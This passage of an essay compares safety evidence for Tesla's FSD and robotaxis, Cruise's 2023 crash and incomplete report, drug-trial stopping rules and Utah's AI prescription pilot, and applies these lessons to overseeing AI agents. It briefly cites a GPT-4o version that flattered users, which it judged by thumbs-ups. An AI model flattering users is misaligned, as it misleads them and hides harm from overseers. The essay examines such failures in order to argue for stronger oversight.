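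Tesla executives went further in public, calling FSD up to ten times safer than human drivers. But a Reuters investigation found that the company had compared crashes that deployed airbags in its own cars with all crashes that required a tow truck. According to Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats*, a like-for-like comparison reduced the advantage to about three times. Even that comparison favored Tesla, because the average Tesla was 4.1 years old and the average US car was 12.8. Tesla says it chose the tow-truck data because those crashes were closest in severity to the ones it counts, but the same federal data listed airbag crashes separately, which would have been a closer match.

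Crash counts are also hard to interpret. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes in July 2026 with Tesla's driver assistance in use, four of them fatal. At 20 million miles a day, that would be one crash every 2.6 million miles, but the crash count includes Tesla's older Autopilot system, which the mileage figure excludes.

Collision rates also depend on the type of road. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blog post by a critic of Tesla, reports that the share of FSD's miles driven on roads other than highways rose from 36 to 42 per cent in about a year. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, quotes Tesla's baseline as one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 elsewhere. At those rates, this shift would raise the overall collision rate by about 7 per cent even if the software hadn't changed.

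### What happened when the supervisor left

Tesla's driverless taxis are a better test of how much supervised miles improved its software. Tesla launched the service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000 miles. Tesla's benchmark for human drivers was one minor collision per 229,000 miles, though Tesla may not count the lightest contacts as collisions.

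Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. In July it said the cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Motorhead's tally of federal reports shows three driverless crashes a month from May to July, so "notable" didn't cover every crash. Even if there had been no crashes over that distance, the rule of three would allow a true rate of up to 7.9 per million miles, about twice the human rate in the IIHS study.

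By the end of September, Motorhead had counted 24 Tesla crashes in nearly two million driverless miles. If Tesla's July mileage is comparable, about nine came in the first 400,000 miles or so and 15 in the next 1.6 million, which would be a clear improvement per mile, although the post presents it as a deterioration. The overall rate is 12 per million miles, three times the human rate if a person would have reported every one of these crashes to the police. If a person would have reported only 22 per cent of them, the share in the IIHS study, Tesla's comparable rate would be 2.6 per million miles, below the human rate. Federal reporting rules changed in 2025, so the right share is probably higher than 22 per cent, but nobody can say by how much without reading the individual reports.

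Tesla's mileage hasn't given it a clear lead in reliability. Electrek reports that before the Austin launch, Tesla filmed the area in detail and doubled its data-labelling staff in Utah to about 300, who worked mainly on making the launch go smoothly. In May 2026 it still had only about 20 cars there without a supervisor. If mileage mattered most, Tesla should have been far ahead of Waymo, although the comparison isn't controlled because Waymo uses different sensors and started earlier.

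One likely reason is that most miles contain nothing new, and the useful ones are rare and hard to find. Tesla looks for them with a "trauma team" of employees who review near misses, according to Carrier Management (2026). Seven former data labellers told Reuters that they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them, though their job showed them far more failures than an ordinary owner sees.

As software improves, people can also become less careful about supervising it. Electrek, a frequent critic of Tesla, says that FSD makes significantly fewer mistakes than it did a year earlier and that drivers are becoming complacent. If the software makes half as many dangerous mistakes but drivers miss twice as large a share of them, the number of crashes stays the same. Users of AI agents create the same problem when they stop reading confirmation requests.

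### Cruise and the incomplete report

Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded quickly in San Francisco in 2023. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report, 38 of them that year. They couldn't calculate a crash rate because Cruise hadn't published the necessary mileage.

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Its software had mistaken the collision for an impact from the side. Cruise's first reports to federal regulators described the collision but left out the dragging. Later that month, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

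Engineers had a software fix ready within weeks, but Cruise found it much harder to regain the trust of regulators, who could no longer rely on its account of a crash.

### How medicines reach patients

A new medicine usually goes through three phases of human trials before a regulator decides whether to approve it. In phase 1, researchers give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to look for dangerous reactions and find a suitable dose. Phase 2 tests it on up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 typically has several hundred to a few thousand patients, whom researchers randomly assign to either the medicine or a comparison group that gets a placebo or an existing treatment. Without the comparison group, researchers might credit the medicine with recoveries that would have happened anyway. AI companies run a similar comparison in an A/B test, but usually to find out which version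 people prefer.

Participants in a medical trial must give informed consent. Researchers explain the trial's purpose, its known risks and the alternatives, and participants can leave at any time. An ethics committee reviews the plan beforehand, so a company can't justify an unreasonable risk just by getting people to sign a form. Accepting an AI agent's terms of service involves no such review.

Trial designers also decide in advance what would make them stop. Many early cancer trials, for example, give a new dose to three patients. If none has a serious reaction, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients try the same dose, and researchers raise it only if none of them reacts badly. If each patient has a probability p of a serious reaction, the chance of moving to a higher dose is

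(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵

This is 91 per cent if one patient in ten would react and 17 per cent if half would. The rule is crude, because six patients provide little evidence, but it prevents researchers from deciding after a bad result that the result is acceptable.

Larger trials often have an independent monitoring board that sees each group's results, which the company and the doctors usually don't see. The board can recommend stopping if the medicine is causing harm, or if it works so well that withholding it would be wrong. Checking the data repeatedly raises the chance of a misleading result. If a board checked five times and used the usual 5 per cent standard each time, a useless medicine would have about a 14 per cent chance of appearing to make a difference. Boards therefore demand much stronger evidence at early checks than at the end.

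In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that often came before sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, and its board stopped that part of the trial early, in 1989. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats doctors were measuring, but they also caused deaths. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it relied on thumbs-ups to judge GPT-4o, and, unlike the trial, it had no independent board watching for harm.

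Monitoring continues after a medicine is approved. A trial with 3,000 people has only a 26 per cent chance of including anyone with a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. Trials also often exclude pregnant women and people with several illnesses, and they may end before slow harm appears. In the United States, manufacturers must report serious and unexpected side effects to the regulator within 15 days of learning of them. Doctors and patients report only some cases, so the count is still incomplete.

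### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a staged pilot of an AI system that makes medical decisions. Nolla Health's software can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review. The software can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

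The table shows the chance that the physician sees at least one wrong prescription, assuming each patient gets one prescription and the physician recognises every mistake.

| True rate of wrong prescriptions | Within the first 100 | Within the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The first stage can therefore reliably detect only error rates of about 3 per cent or more. It does so safely, because the physician can correct each mistake before the patient gets the medicine. After 500 prescriptions without an error, the upper limit on the error rate falls to about 0.6 per cent, but a mistake among the last 400 may reach a patient before anyone notices.

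Errors that affect a small group are harder to find. Suppose one patient in 50 is pregnant, and the software wrongly gives one in ten pregnant patients a treatment that isn't recommended in pregnancy. The overall error rate is then 1 in 500, so the physician has an 18 per cent chance of seeing the error among the first 100 patients and a 63 per cent chance among the first 500.

How well the last stage works depends on the size of the weekly sample. Suppose the software writes 1,000 prescriptions a week and the physician checks 50. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the physician will need about 60 weeks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error. If an update makes one in 50 wrong, the physician will need only three weeks. In both cases, about 60 patients will have received a wrong prescription by then. The physician sees one prescription in 20, so the chance of missing all of k errors is 0.95ᵏ,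 which falls to 5 per cent when k is about 59, whatever the error rate. To reduce the number of patients affected, the physician has to check a larger share of prescriptions.

For acne creams, 60 mistakes may be tolerable, since most would cause irritation or leave the acne untreated. Much of the patients' safety comes from the short list of treatments. The same checks would be far too weak for an agent that could transfer someone's savings.

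According to Becker's, the pilot loosens oversight after a set number of patients, but reaching that number doesn't guarantee that the software performs well. Utah could also require, say, no wrong prescriptions among the first 100. Software that gets 1 in 20 prescriptions wrong would almost never pass, but software that gets 1 in 100 wrong would still pass 37 per cent of the time. If the state considered a 1-in-100 error rate unacceptable, it would need a longer first stage.

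### Reporting harm and stopping a release

US rules require a company to report a qualifying driverless-car crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. This makes it easier to decide what to report, because nobody has to prove first that the software was to blame. A similar rule for agents could require a company to report any refund, payment dispute or data recovery that followed an agent's action within a set period. Some reports would involve agents that had done nothing wrong, but investigators could rule those out later.

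Federal rules require companies to report driverless-car crashes but not mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Researchers therefore can't calculate how often other companies' cars crash. AI companies already log the tasks their agents attempt, so they could publish totals with fairly little effort, as OpenAI did for its replayed programming tasks.

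Outsiders can also start an investigation into a car. In September 2026 someone sent a request to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, with three video links as evidence that Tesla's driverless taxis were speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) shows that the regulator opened a review 16 days later, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The review may find nothing, but the regulator has to decide whether to grant the request. A person whose AI assistant has wrongly cancelled a flight can complain to the company, post about it or sue, but none of these normally leads an outside body to examine whether the same fault threatens other users.

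For most agents, the company alone also decides when to widen access. Operator's users, for example, had only OpenAI's promise to expand access slowly as it learned. Waymo makes many such decisions itself but needs California's permission to sell driverless rides there. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has examined the trials.

### Where agents differ

A medicine stays the same molecule throughout a trial, but Cursor can release a new version of its programming agent every five hours. A trial lasting months would test a version that had already been replaced. Requiring a full trial for every update would also delay fixes, including urgent ones. Letting every small update through isn't safe either, as the version of GPT-4o that flattered users showed.

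Agents' tasks also vary much more than car journeys. Driving in San Francisco is harder than driving on an empty highway, but an agent might order socks in one task and delete a database in the next, and an average failure rate across the two means very little. A regulator would need separate counts for at least purchases, messages and deletions. There is also no good human benchmark for these tasks. Police records show roughly how often people crash, but nobody publishes data on how often human assistants make mistakes such as booking the wrong flight.

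The case for accepting risk is also weaker for most personal agents than for driverless cars. If Waymo's figures are right, its cars had prevented 841 injury crashes by the end of June 2026, or about one for every 320,000 miles. Delaying a car that safe would leave more people injured. Most personal agents save their users time, which is valuable but rarely worth a serious injury to somebody else. But companies can refund users for many of an agent's mistakes, so it would be excessive to treat a restaurant-booking assistant as strictly as a cancer drug.

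When an AI company replaces an agent's underlying model, a reasonable compromise would be to follow Waymo's approach to new vehicles. In July 2026 Waymo began testing its system in a Hyundai Ioniq 5 with a specialist on board, even though its other cars had already driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. The AI company could similarly bring back confirmations for purchases and deletions, and let users switch them off again only after the new model has completed a set number of tasks with few enough errors.
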